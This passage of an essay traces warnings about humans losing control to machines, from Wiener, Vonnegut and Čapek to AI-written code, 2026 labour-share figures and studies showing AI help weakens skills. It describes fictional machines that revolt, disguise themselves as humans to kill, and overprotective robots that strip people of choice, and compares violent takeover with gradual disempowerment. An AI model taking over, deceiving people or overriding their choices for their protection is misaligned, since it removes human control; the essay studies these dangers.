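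Computer checking doesn't explain why the result is true. But a version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that computer checks had confirmed it too. Reading it at the same speed would take less than a month. A shorter proof can still be obscure, but people have a much better chance of understanding what the machine did.

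Software is a harder test, because programs act on the world. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). It also reported that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it themselves.

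If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 (an invented figure), the increase that Anthropic reported would bring this to at least 4,500 lines, which would take at least twelve and a half hours to read at ten seconds a line. The engineer can't read everything closely, and has to rely on tests, on other programs that review code, or on reading only the parts that look risky. This puts engineers in the position of the Roman with the clever slave, since they gain most of the extra speed by not doing the work again themselves. It doesn't show that the company has lost control of its software, because engineers can try out a change before they release it and can often reverse it afterwards, which they couldn't do with a missile.

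Better checking tools could relieve some of this pressure. Where engineers can state exactly what a program must do, a computer can sometimes prove that the program does it, however long the code is. For most software, nobody has written such a statement, and it is often harder to write than the statement of a theorem. Rosenberg noted in 1980 that methods for verifying programs mostly deal with the program and not with the larger system of people and purposes around it. A computer could correctly prove that the program in Wiener's factory produced as many bottles as possible, but the owner would still go bankrupt.

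## Vonnegut and Wiener: workers lose their income, purpose and influence

The bottle factory in Wiener's 1960 paper ruins its owner, but in 1949 Wiener was more worried about the people such a factory would no longer employ. That August, he wrote to Walter Reuther, leader of the American car workers' union. A large industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment, and he had refused to advise it.

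In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) described what he would have told the company to build. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, move shafts and other equipment in response, then measure the result and correct itself. He thought this would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave car assembly lines as an example.

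His refusal would only delay this, because other people were having the same ideas. So he offered to support the union, without payment, in either of two policies. It could help make the machines and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea altogether. If the union wasn't interested, he would probably have to look for a company with a decent labour policy. But he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with the machines and strong enough to keep control of them.

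### Competing with a machine for wages

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had mostly replaced muscle, so that someone with only physical strength to sell could now, at best, make a living by cleaning up after a bulldozer. He expected computers to replace people who made simple judgements for a living, in offices as well as factories. He thought some jobs would be safe for a while, such as those in a corner grocery, which was too small to afford the equipment, or a corner garage, where the work was too varied.

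He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it might or might not have. Anyone who competes with slaves, he said, has to accept the economic conditions of slaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $20,000, lasts ten years and needs $1,000 a year for power and repairs. If it does the work of two people, an employer has no reason to pay either of them more than this:

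highest yearly wage = ($20,000 ÷ 10 + $1,000) ÷ 2 = $1,500

The worker's rent and grocery bills don't affect the limit. If the next model costs $10,000, the limit falls to $1,000. The argument depends on the price of the machine. Large computers then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Wiener thought one good enough to run a factory would cost only a few thousand once companies made them in moderate numbers.

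The limit applies only to work the machine can do. A worker who can earn $3,000 somewhere else won't stay for $1,500, so Wiener also had to assume there would be too few other jobs. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He thought it might even ruin the companies that had automated, presumably because people without wages don't buy cars. But an industrialist could take a quick profit and get out before the crash. He guessed the new machines would take ten to twenty years to arrive, or less than five if there was another big war.

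In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener was less gloomy because he had met many managers who took the danger seriously. But about ten years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjecture.

Wiener also worried that machines could be used to control people. In a 1948 review of his *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, a Dominican friar named Dubarle had imagined a governing machine that would collect information about markets and public opinion, predict what people would do, and work out the best policy for the state. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He thought its "real danger" was that one person or a small group might use it to increase their control over everyone else. He said that people could also do this without a machine, by running an army or a corporation as if its members were cogs.

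This comes close to answering which people would lose control, a question Butler left open by writing only of "man". If a few officials run the governing machine, most people have lost control to those officials rather than to the machine. Mass unemployment would make this easier, because a ruler or employer who needs few workers has less reason to listen to them. Kurt Vonnegut wrote a novel about that situation.

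### The workers of Ilium

After the Second World War, Vonnegut worked for General Electric, where he saw a computer-operated milling machine cut rotors for jet engines. A skilled machinist would otherwise have done this difficult and expensive work. In a 1973 interview he said that letting a little box make all the decisions made perfect sense and wasn't vicious, but that it was too bad for the "human beings who got their dignity from their jobs". He responded with the novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which a character credits Wiener with the idea of a second industrial revolution.

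In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a war speeds up automation, as Wiener had predicted. While most Americans are away fighting, managers and engineers learn to run factories with only a few workers. Ten years after the war, the managers and engineers of Ilium, New York, live on one side of the river, and nearly everyone else lives on the other, in a district called Homestead.

Rudy Hertz was a machinist so good that a team of young engineers, including the novel's hero, Paul Proteus, recorded his movements on tape as he worked a lathe. Hertz was proud that they chose him. The tape can now run any number of lathes. Hertz's skill is still in constant use, unlike the skill that disappears from disuse in Forster's story, but he is no longer paid for it. When Paul meets him years later in a Homestead bar, Hertz puts a coin in the player piano and they watch the keys go up and down with nobody sitting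 there.

A huge computer called EPICAC XIV calculates how much of everything the country should make and how many people it needs for each kind of work. Test scores decide who can go to college and become an engineer or a manager. People who can't do any job better or more cheaply than a machine have to choose between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which does public works such as filling potholes. They aren't poor, and their houses are full of appliances. A payroll machine deducts the instalments and insurance from their wages before they are paid. A visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, keeps calling them slaves, although his American guide repeatedly tells him that they are citizens.

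Engineers can lose their jobs too. The engineer Bud Calhoun invents a device that does his job, and the personnel machines dismiss him because his kind of job no longer exists.

### Why an income isn't enough

Many people in Homestead still have useful abilities. When Paul's car breaks down, a man from the Corps fixes it with a gasket cut from the sweatband of his hat. But he can't work as a mechanic, because only test scores count in the machines' decisions and his rule him out. Paul's wife, Anita, despises the people of Homestead, where she would be living if Paul hadn't married her. An ordinary housewife does her laundry in a tub because her ultrasonic washer has broken. She is in no hurry to have it mended, because the work gives her something to do.

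Their loss of influence is less obvious. If Hertz and his fellow machinists had gone on strike before the engineers made the tape, the factory would have had to negotiate or close, whereas a strike by the Corps would just leave more potholes unrepaired. People in Homestead can't put much pressure on companies by shopping elsewhere, because the payroll machine has already committed most of their money. They still elect a president, but he only reads speeches and makes no decisions, and the Shah's guide reflects that politics and government now hardly touch. If the managers cut everyone's benefits, people in Homestead could do little about it except riot. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose the same kind of leverage because of AI.

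Many people today have influence without working. Pensioners have it because politicians want their votes, and rich heirs have it because of what they own. Vonnegut's workers are powerless only because he has also made their votes useless and left them owning nothing that matters, which makes his warning narrower than it first appears. This strengthens the case for Wiener's suggestion that the union should help to make the machines, because workers who owned the machines would have an income that no manager could cancel and some say in how to use them. Owning a share in the lathes would make Hertz richer and more influential, but it wouldn't give him back his purpose.

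### Mending the machines they smashed

The rebels in *Player Piano* call themselves the Ghost Shirt Society and make Paul their figurehead because people know his name. When the government puts him on trial, crowds riot and free him. They then go much further than the leaders had planned, wrecking useful and useless machines alike. The army soon surrounds Ilium.

Walking through the ruins, the leaders find a crowd around a broken drinks machine. The man who cut the gasket is repairing it. People cheer when it lights up, although hardly anyone likes the orange drink it serves, and then they look for something else to fix. The leaders surrender to the army.

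The people of Ilium have an understandable reason for rebuilding the machines that replaced them. They wanted to use their skills on something that mattered to other people, and the wreckage lets them do it for the first time in years. But if they mend everything, the tapes will run the lathes again and nobody will need their skills. Butler's mill owner buys new looms because a competitor would otherwise ruin him. The people of Ilium rebuild without that pressure because they enjoy the work, just as Bud Calhoun enjoyed inventing the device that eliminated his job.

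Wiener told a story about a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about its mechanism but hardly at all about the music. Wiener used the story to explain the difference between "know-how" and "know-what", knowing what one's purposes should be. The crowd at Vonnegut's drinks machine has a lot of know-how. But the scene is poor evidence that people could never choose which machines to mend, because the crowd has had only a few hours, with an army outside the town. With more time, they might have repaired the water pumps and left the lathes for Hertz to operate.

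### Whether new jobs keep appearing

Twenty years after Wiener's book came out, America had nothing like the unemployment he predicted. In Language Log's *AI panics*, the linguist Mark Liberman says Wiener got the timing wrong because he seriously underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognize patterns and control complicated robots. But a reader replied that General Motors installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961, and that by the end of the 1970s Fiat was advertising a car as built by robots. The unemployment could still come if Wiener was wrong only about the date, but if he was wrong about the economics, it may not come even when the machines are good enough.

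Many economists think he was wrong about the economics. Another reader of Language Log gives their usual argument, which is that a technology that destroys jobs also creates them, since someone has to make, sell and repair the machines and teach people to use them. Lower prices can also create jobs. If robots make a car $1,000 cheaper, the buyer can spend the savings on restaurant meals, and the restaurant needs cooks. The record so far supports the economists. After more than seventy years of automation, the American unemployment rate in September 2026 was 4.2%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). But the laid-off car worker may not be able to cook, which was Eliot's worry in 1879, and cooking may not pay as well.

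The argument also assumes that people can still do something machines can't do as cheaply. When engines replaced muscle, workers could move to jobs that needed eyes, hands and judgement. A machine with all of these could do those jobs too, including the ones in a restaurant kitchen. Economists can rightly reply that people would still have work, because the number of machines would be limited and owners would use them where they had the greatest advantage. But that work might not pay a decent wage. If an hour of machine time costs $5 and does ten hours of a person's work, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Wiener's limit would then apply to every trade, except where customers insist on a human being, as they might with a priest or a footballer. Nobody knows how many people such jobs could support.

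Current forecasts are much milder. Two Goldman Sachs analysts, whose work UA.News summarizes, think AI could affect a quarter of all working hours and displace 6–7% of jobs while companies adopt it, though they also expect it to create new ones. That would be hard on millions of people, but most workers would keep their jobs, unlike those in Vonnegut's Ilium.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

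If machines were replacing workers on Vonnegut's scale, labour's share of income, the part of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, would probably fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) had reported 52.8% for the second quarter, but the Bureau has since revised its data.

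The Commerce Department measures pay against a different total, the country's gross domestic income. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that workers received 49.6% of that income in the third quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. The year 2026 is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

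These figures fit the warning, but most of the fall came too early for current AI to have caused it. The Bureau's measure stood at 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby, and has averaged about 55.6% this decade, according to UA.News. It has dropped 10.9 points since 2000, and only 2.6 of those points are below this decade's average. Even if AI caused all 2.6, something else caused about three quarters of the fall. This calculation is rough because the Bureau revises its figures. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad. Older kinds of automation probably contributed too, so Wiener may have been partly right.

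Workers can buy more than they could in 2000, even though they get a smaller share of what they produce. Output per hour has risen 66% since the end of 2000, while hourly pay has risen 25% after inflation, Hindustan Times reports, though part of the gap comes from using different measures of inflation.

The recent drop in labour's share is harder to interpret. Domestic corporate profits before tax rose 23.4% in a year, to a record 13.2% of domestic income. AI may have caused some of this without replacing any workers, because companies such as Nvidia make enormous profits selling the chips it runs on. Those profits lower labour's share even if every worker keeps their job.

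Output also grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked grew by only 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Automation would produce this pattern, but employers may also have had fewer people to hire. UA.News reports an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025. If pay and hiring fell mainly in jobs that AI can largely do, rather than in similar jobs that it can't, that would be much better evidence that AI was the cause.

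Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) quotes Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, who says the main reason for the decline is that workers "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages". Vonnegut's workers lose their bargaining power when machines take their jobs, whereas Gould's explanation doesn't require anyone to have lost a job. Automation could still contribute to the weak leverage she describes, since an employer can hold wages down just by threatening to automate.

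American workers still have some of the political influence that Vonnegut's characters lost. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politicians to push back if labour's share of income continues to fall sharply. Hindustan Times reports that anger about living costs had already helped the Democrats win big in the 2026 midterm elections.

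## How these warnings differ from stories of robot violence

Vonnegut's rioters smash machines that can't fight back, whereas in the better-known stories machines attack people. An attack is in one respect the more serious danger, because people who depend on a machine may one day learn to manage without it, but an extinct species can't recover. Machines wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to wipe them out, but they would need weapons, large numbers and some reason to attack, all of which people supply in the most convincing stories.

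In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), an artificial creature begins to kill because people have treated it cruelly. Its maker, Victor Frankenstein, abandons it in disgust, and others repeatedly drive it away. When it asks him for a mate, he starts to make one, then tears her apart because he fears that the pair would have children who might threaten the human race. Forty-five years before Butler's letter, Shelley was already writing about artificial beings that might reproduce. But Frankenstein works alone and finishes only one creature, which is mainly a danger to his family and friends.

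### Čapek's robots

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* appeared in Czech in 1920 and in an English stage version in 1923. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) calls it the first science fiction story about a machine uprising.

The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are made of an artificial living substance, not metal. A factory on a remote island mixes them a thousand at a time and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. Their designer, the engineer young Rossum, wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out everything that didn't help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half people for less than a cent an hour, including its food. Busman, the business manager, says factories will "go pop like chestnuts" if they don't buy robots at once. Butler's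 mill owners faced the same pressure. Domin, the general manager, admits that workers everywhere will lose their jobs, but he promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

Over the next ten years, American workers smash the robots that have replaced them, and people give the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and that another week has passed without a human birth. Dr Gall, the head of research, can't explain the lack of births, except to say that people are becoming superfluous. Universities have petitioned for fewer robots, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering. Nobody dares to propose stopping production,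 because robots are too convenient.

The early robots want nothing, so they have no reason to revolt. Visiting preachers and anarchists make speeches to them, and they remember every word but don't act on any of it. Gall then works on giving them nerves that feel pain, because they keep putting their hands into machinery and breaking their fingers. He admits that pain won't make them happier. Later he secretly makes a few hundred robots more like people. Domin's wife, Helena, has asked him to do this because she hopes that robots who are a little more human won't hate people. Domin tells her that "Nobody can hate man more than man." Helena has put one of the new robots, Radius, in charge of the library so that he can read everything, and he announces that he wants to be master over people.

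Busman blames the number of robots rather than Gall, since only about one robot in a million is of the new kind. Robots by then outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and he says that demand, rather than the management, determined how many were made. Their numbers explain why the robots could win, but not why they wanted to fight. A few hundred resentful robots would have been a police matter if millions of others hadn't followed them, and those millions would have gone on working without leaders.

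In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots issue a manifesto ordering all robots to kill every human being, spare the factories and go back to work. Robots wear out within about twenty years and can't reproduce, and only the factory's managers have Rossum's formula for making more, so the managers decide to exchange it for their lives. Then Helena confesses that she burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory so that people would be needed again and have children. If she had burned them ten years earlier, the robots would have died out within a generation, but now people have nothing left to bargain with.

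In Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later they are running nine million spindles day and night, though they have run out of room to store the goods and there are no people to use them. Eight million robots have died that year, and the survivors beg Alquist for the formula for making more robots, which he never knew.

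Čapek's robots are a problem for Butler, who expected machines to look after people for as long as the machines needed them. The robots needed people but killed them anyway, because they assumed that the formula for making robots would survive. Being needed protects people only if the machines know that they need them.

Goode notes that readers often take stories of slave revolt as comments on their own time, and that *R.U.R.* addressed the industrial conflicts of its period. On that reading, the robots stand for ill-treated workers, and employers can avoid a revolt by treating them better. This explains the revolt but not why people in the play stop having children, which would have ended the human race even if the robots had been content.

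### Weapons that kill without a grievance

In *Second Variety*, Dick (1953) imagined machines that kill people though no one has wronged them. The Soviet Union has almost won a war against the American side, whose governments have fled to the Moon, when the Americans introduce "claws". These small metal spheres find living things by their warmth and attack them with spinning blades. American troops wear a wristband whose radiation keeps the claws away. Some of the soldiers hate the claws, but they tell each other that the Russians would have invented them if the Americans hadn't.

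Automatic factories underground make the claws and improve them. People stay away because going near is too dangerous, and the factories eventually begin to produce their own designs. One looks like a wounded soldier who begs to come into a bunker. Another looks like a thin little boy holding a teddy bear. Soldiers let these machines in, and the machines let in hundreds more. The new types, which one survivor says are only "carrying out the original idea," kill soldiers on both sides. The wristbands no longer work against them because they have a lead lining.

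The designers built the claws themselves to kill anything warm, but relied on wristbands to protect their own side. The claws that the factories later redesigned still killed people, but the wristbands no longer stopped them. Dick doesn't explain how the factories chose their designs. If they kept the ones that reached the most people, the process would be the selection Butler described, except that it would favor killing instead of usefulness.

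At the end of the story, an American officer called Hendricks tells a young woman how to reach the secret base on the Moon, and learns too late that she is another type of claw. He also realizes that one type has designed a bomb to destroy the others. Dick was less interested in the factories than in how to tell who is human and who only appears to be. He called this his "grand theme" in a comment that Philip K. Dick Fans reprints. The story isn't much of a forecast about weapons, but it does show that a machine can be deadly without malice.

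### Six points of comparison

| | Violent takeover | Loss of control without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aims | Common, but not necessary | Not necessary, and usually absent |
| Speed | Days or weeks once the attack starts | Years or generations |
| Decisive steps | Machines attack | People buy, sign, delegate and vote |
| Consent | None | Usually given to each step, seldom to the result |
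| Warning signs | Killings and seizures that nobody can miss | Small losses that people get used to |
| Remedy | Keep weapons from machines, limit what they can do, be able to shut them down | Keep skills and alternatives, and the power to overrule machines |

Hostility is a poor way to tell these warnings from stories of robot violence. Radius, in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, hates people, but the claws in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" feel nothing toward them. A machine that hated people might also do better to avoid violence, make itself indispensable and wait.

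The difference in speed depends on when one starts measuring, because gradual dependence can be the first stage of a sudden attack. The revolt in *R.U.R.* takes about a week, but it follows ten years in which people gave robots their work and their guns. The robots could seize the railways, ships and telegraphs quickly because many of them already worked as sailors and soldiers.

Consent makes gradual disempowerment harder to object to. The people killed by robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* didn't agree to die, whereas Underhill's wife in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" accepts a free trial of the humanoids, though she doesn't agree to what it leads to.

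An attack also gives everybody a reason to act on the same day, though it may be too late by then. People who are slowly losing control have much more time, but no particular day on which to act. Forster's Vashti couldn't even find out whether anyone else heard the sighs in her music. Čapek's managers had less excuse, because for years some robots had been throwing down their work and gnashing their teeth. The managers treated this as a mechanical fault and sent those robots to be crushed. Domin was worried enough to order a gunboat six months before the revolt, but he kept the factory open.

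Remedies for robot violence often don't work for dependence on machines, and vice versa. A reliable off switch would have stopped the claws, the killer robots in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", but in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" it would have killed everyone who lived underground. Teaching people to grow food and repair machines would have saved many of Forster's characters, but it would have been little help to Dick's soldiers in a bunker full of claws.

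### How a rule against harm can take away control

Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, would have stopped both Čapek's Radius and Dick's claws, provided that nobody could remove it. Asimov thought that people worried too much about machines escaping their makers' safeguards, and Goode notes that he criticized this fear as the "Frankenstein complex".

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a person, but it also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. If a woman is frying chips while her household robot watches, the ban on injury requires only that the robot not burn her. The duty to prevent harm gives it a reason to take the pan away, since hot fat sometimes catches fire. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so a robot with this duty has a reason to interfere in nearly everything. Williamson's humanoids follow this reasoning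 so far that they perform brain surgery on people.

Without the duty to prevent harm, a robot would let the woman keep her frying pan, but it could also stand by while a child drowned. A ban on injury alone would not have helped Vonnegut's machinists either, because a tape that runs a lathe doesn't injure anyone.

A robot that put obedience first would leave the pan alone if the woman told it to, but it would also obey generals. Čapek's obedient robot soldiers killed 700,000 civilians. Sledge built the humanoids so that nobody could use them for such a massacre, but they made everyone captive.

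Human rescuers are better at protecting people without controlling them. A lifeguard pulls out a drowning swimmer without closing the beach, and in many countries a competent adult can refuse medical treatment. A robot could follow a similar rule: never injure anyone, step in only when the danger is immediate, and leave adults alone if they ask. Under that rule, the Underhills could have kept their kitchen as it was. But somebody has to judge which dangers are immediate and which adults are competent, and an overprotective machine could use those judgements to regain all the control the rule was meant to deny it. The rule would also do nothing about dependence, because a society can forget how to repair its machines even if no machine ever injures anyone.

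### Stories of both kinds

Several of these works depict both disempowerment and violence. Čapek's people are dependent and dying out before the robots revolt. Forster's Machine drags Kuno back underground, and the authorities expel dissenters to die on the surface. The humanoids operate on people who object to them. Dick's war machines escaped human control because nobody was watching the factories.

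One way to test the distinction is to imagine each story without force and ask whether people would still lose control. In *R.U.R.* they would, since no children are being born. In "The Machine Stops", Kuno might have stayed on the surface, but nearly everyone else would have remained in their rooms until the air failed. Asimov's Machines use no force, so nothing would change. Williamson's story is harder to judge. Underhill would still have lost his business, because the humanoids took it lawfully, but Sledge might have reached the controls and rewritten the humanoids' directive. The plot of "Second Variety" depends entirely on force.

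So the distinction is good for classifying ways of losing control but poor for classifying stories, since a single story can contain both. Force also serves different purposes in these stories. Čapek's robots use it to gain control. In Forster's and Williamson's stories, people have already given up most of their control, and force stops the few who resist from taking it back. Most people never encounter this force, so peace in a society doesn't show that people are free to give up their machines, because it may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

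### What the public fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, the survey of 300 works, Cave and Dihal treat control as the link between each hope and its matching fear. They pair the hope for ease with the fear of obsolescence, the hope for much longer lives with the fear of losing one's identity, the hope for satisfied desires with the fear of alienation, and the hope for power over others with the fear of an uprising. *R.U.R.* contains two of these pairs. People first buy robots to escape work and become superfluous, then buy them as soldiers and face a revolt.

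In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the same four pairs of hopes and fears in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and each fear, in random order, and rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, "excited" means 8 to 10, and "likely" means 8 to 10 on a similar scale.

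| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
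| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

After a century of stories about robot revolts, slightly more people worried about obsolescence than about an uprising, and more people thought obsolescence was likely. More people were also worried than excited about two of the supposed hopes, a perfect artificial friend and smarter weapons.

The survey's wording makes it hard to separate the two kinds of fear. The sentence for "uprising" was only that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", with no mention of violence. Someone who expected kindly masters like Butler's could have agreed with it as readily as someone who expected a violent revolt like Radius's. The sentence for "obsolescence" combined relying too much on machines with losing jobs, relationships and social life to them, and Cave and colleagues acknowledge that it overlapped with the one for "alienation". A survey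 that distinguished the two fears would have to ask separately about losing abilities, losing work, losing control and coming under attack.

Many respondents already felt powerless, though not because of anything a machine had done. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said they lacked the expertise, and others said companies and politicians never listen.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a later British survey in which two-thirds said that governments should regulate AI companies closely, even if this slows development. More than half supported taxing companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining. Regulation could address either kind of danger, while retraining helps only with lost work. One in five also thought AI would lead to civil unrest, which would mean violence by people rather than by machines. In *R.U.R.*, people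 first armed the robots to put down a workers' revolt.

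## Does relying on machines weaken people or extend their powers?

Forster and Campbell assumed that people grow feeble when machines do everything for them. But someone with a bicycle can travel farther than someone without one, and is probably fitter too. Butler, who began these warnings in 1863, was also one of the first to argue against them.

### Machines as extra limbs

In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865, roughly "drunken late-night study"), Butler calls it a mistake to treat machines as living things that will triumph over people. The piece appeared in the same Christchurch newspaper as his first letter, and in it he blames the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. Both are in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

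Butler starts with an ape that learns to carry a stick. The limbs of other animals change only through natural selection, over millions of years, but people can add to theirs on purpose. He thinks the stick helped apes to walk upright, then served them as a weapon and a lever. Handling more things gave them more to think about, so their minds improved along with their bodies. A nineteenth-century Englishman has many more of these "extra-corporaneous limbs". He keeps his memory in a pocket-book, puts up an umbrella when it rains, and shares a train, a "seven-leagued foot", with five hundred other people. On this theory, the Englishman is no more a servant of the train than of his own legs.

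The second Erewhonian writer in Butler's novel also treats tools as extensions of the body. He says that a man digging with a spade has in effect lengthened his forearm, and that a leg is only a better wooden leg than anyone can make.

But a railway company can raise its fares or close the line, while nobody can charge a man for using his own legs. Butler saw part of this problem. He says the greatest physical difference between people is now between rich and poor, because only the rich can go from New Zealand to England whenever they like. He also lists a coachman among the limbs of a well-developed Englishman, though the coachman might have disagreed. If a machine extends the powers of whoever controls it, it may do little for the people who only use it or work on it.

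The Irish physicist J. D. Bernal took the idea of added limbs much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined that after a long ordinary life, people could have their brains moved into a cylinder and connected to mechanical senses and limbs, and that several brains could later be joined into one mind. Bernal expected many people to refuse. He thought humanity might then split in two, with the altered people going into space and the rest staying on Earth in "a human zoo", so well managed that they wouldn't know they were in one. They would be much like Butler's domesticated people, except that their keepers would once have been human.

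In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who worked on computers, proposed that computers do the preparatory work for thinking while people set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. In one case he spent hours calculating to make some data comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

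Licklider assumed that people could hand over the preparation without getting worse at the judging. That may not be true, since a scientist who plots her own data sometimes notices a strange point that she would have missed in a finished graph. He also accepted that machines might eventually do most of the thinking by themselves, and guessed that the partnership before then could last ten years or five hundred.

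### Plato's complaint about writing

The dispute is much older than machinery. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and promises King Thamus that it will improve people's memories. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will read about many things without a teacher and think they know what they don't. Socrates adds that a reader who asks a text what it means only gets the same words again.

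Thamus was probably right that people would memorize less, though nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing. But people who wanted to keep the ability could, and many Muslims still learn the whole Quran by heart. Writing also gave people laws they could look up, histories longer than anyone could recite, and mathematics that builds on proofs from centuries earlier, and hardly anyone would now give all that up for a better memory.

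Worries about AI may not come to look as silly as Socrates's objection to writing, because AI can do work that a book leaves to the reader. Someone who reads a geometry book still has to follow the proof herself. An AI assistant can do her exercises for her, though it can also answer her questions, which Socrates complained that writing could not do.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

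Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of AI help with mathematics practice, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had only the usual resources, such as textbooks.

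Students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the control group's during practice, but 17% lower when they later had to work alone. The practice grades alone would have made the AI look like a great success. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, raised practice grades by 127%, and its users avoided most of the later loss. The hints seem to have helped, but despite their much higher practice grades, these students did not outperform the control group when they worked alone.

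Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, some participants had an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the next three problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

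Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone without help first. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. AI probably did make people somewhat worse at the next few problems, but the second experiment's smaller estimate is more reliable.

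How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems by themselves. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%. But the participants chose how to use it, and the ones who ignored it may have been more determined. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so some people may also have stopped trying once the work became tedious.

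Programmers had more reason to care about their results, since programming was their job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none had used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others didn't.

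Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
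| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The best score comes from two people, so it could easily be luck. But the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' results and suggests that people can get help from AI and still learn if they keep doing the part that teaches them. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than having the AI write everything.

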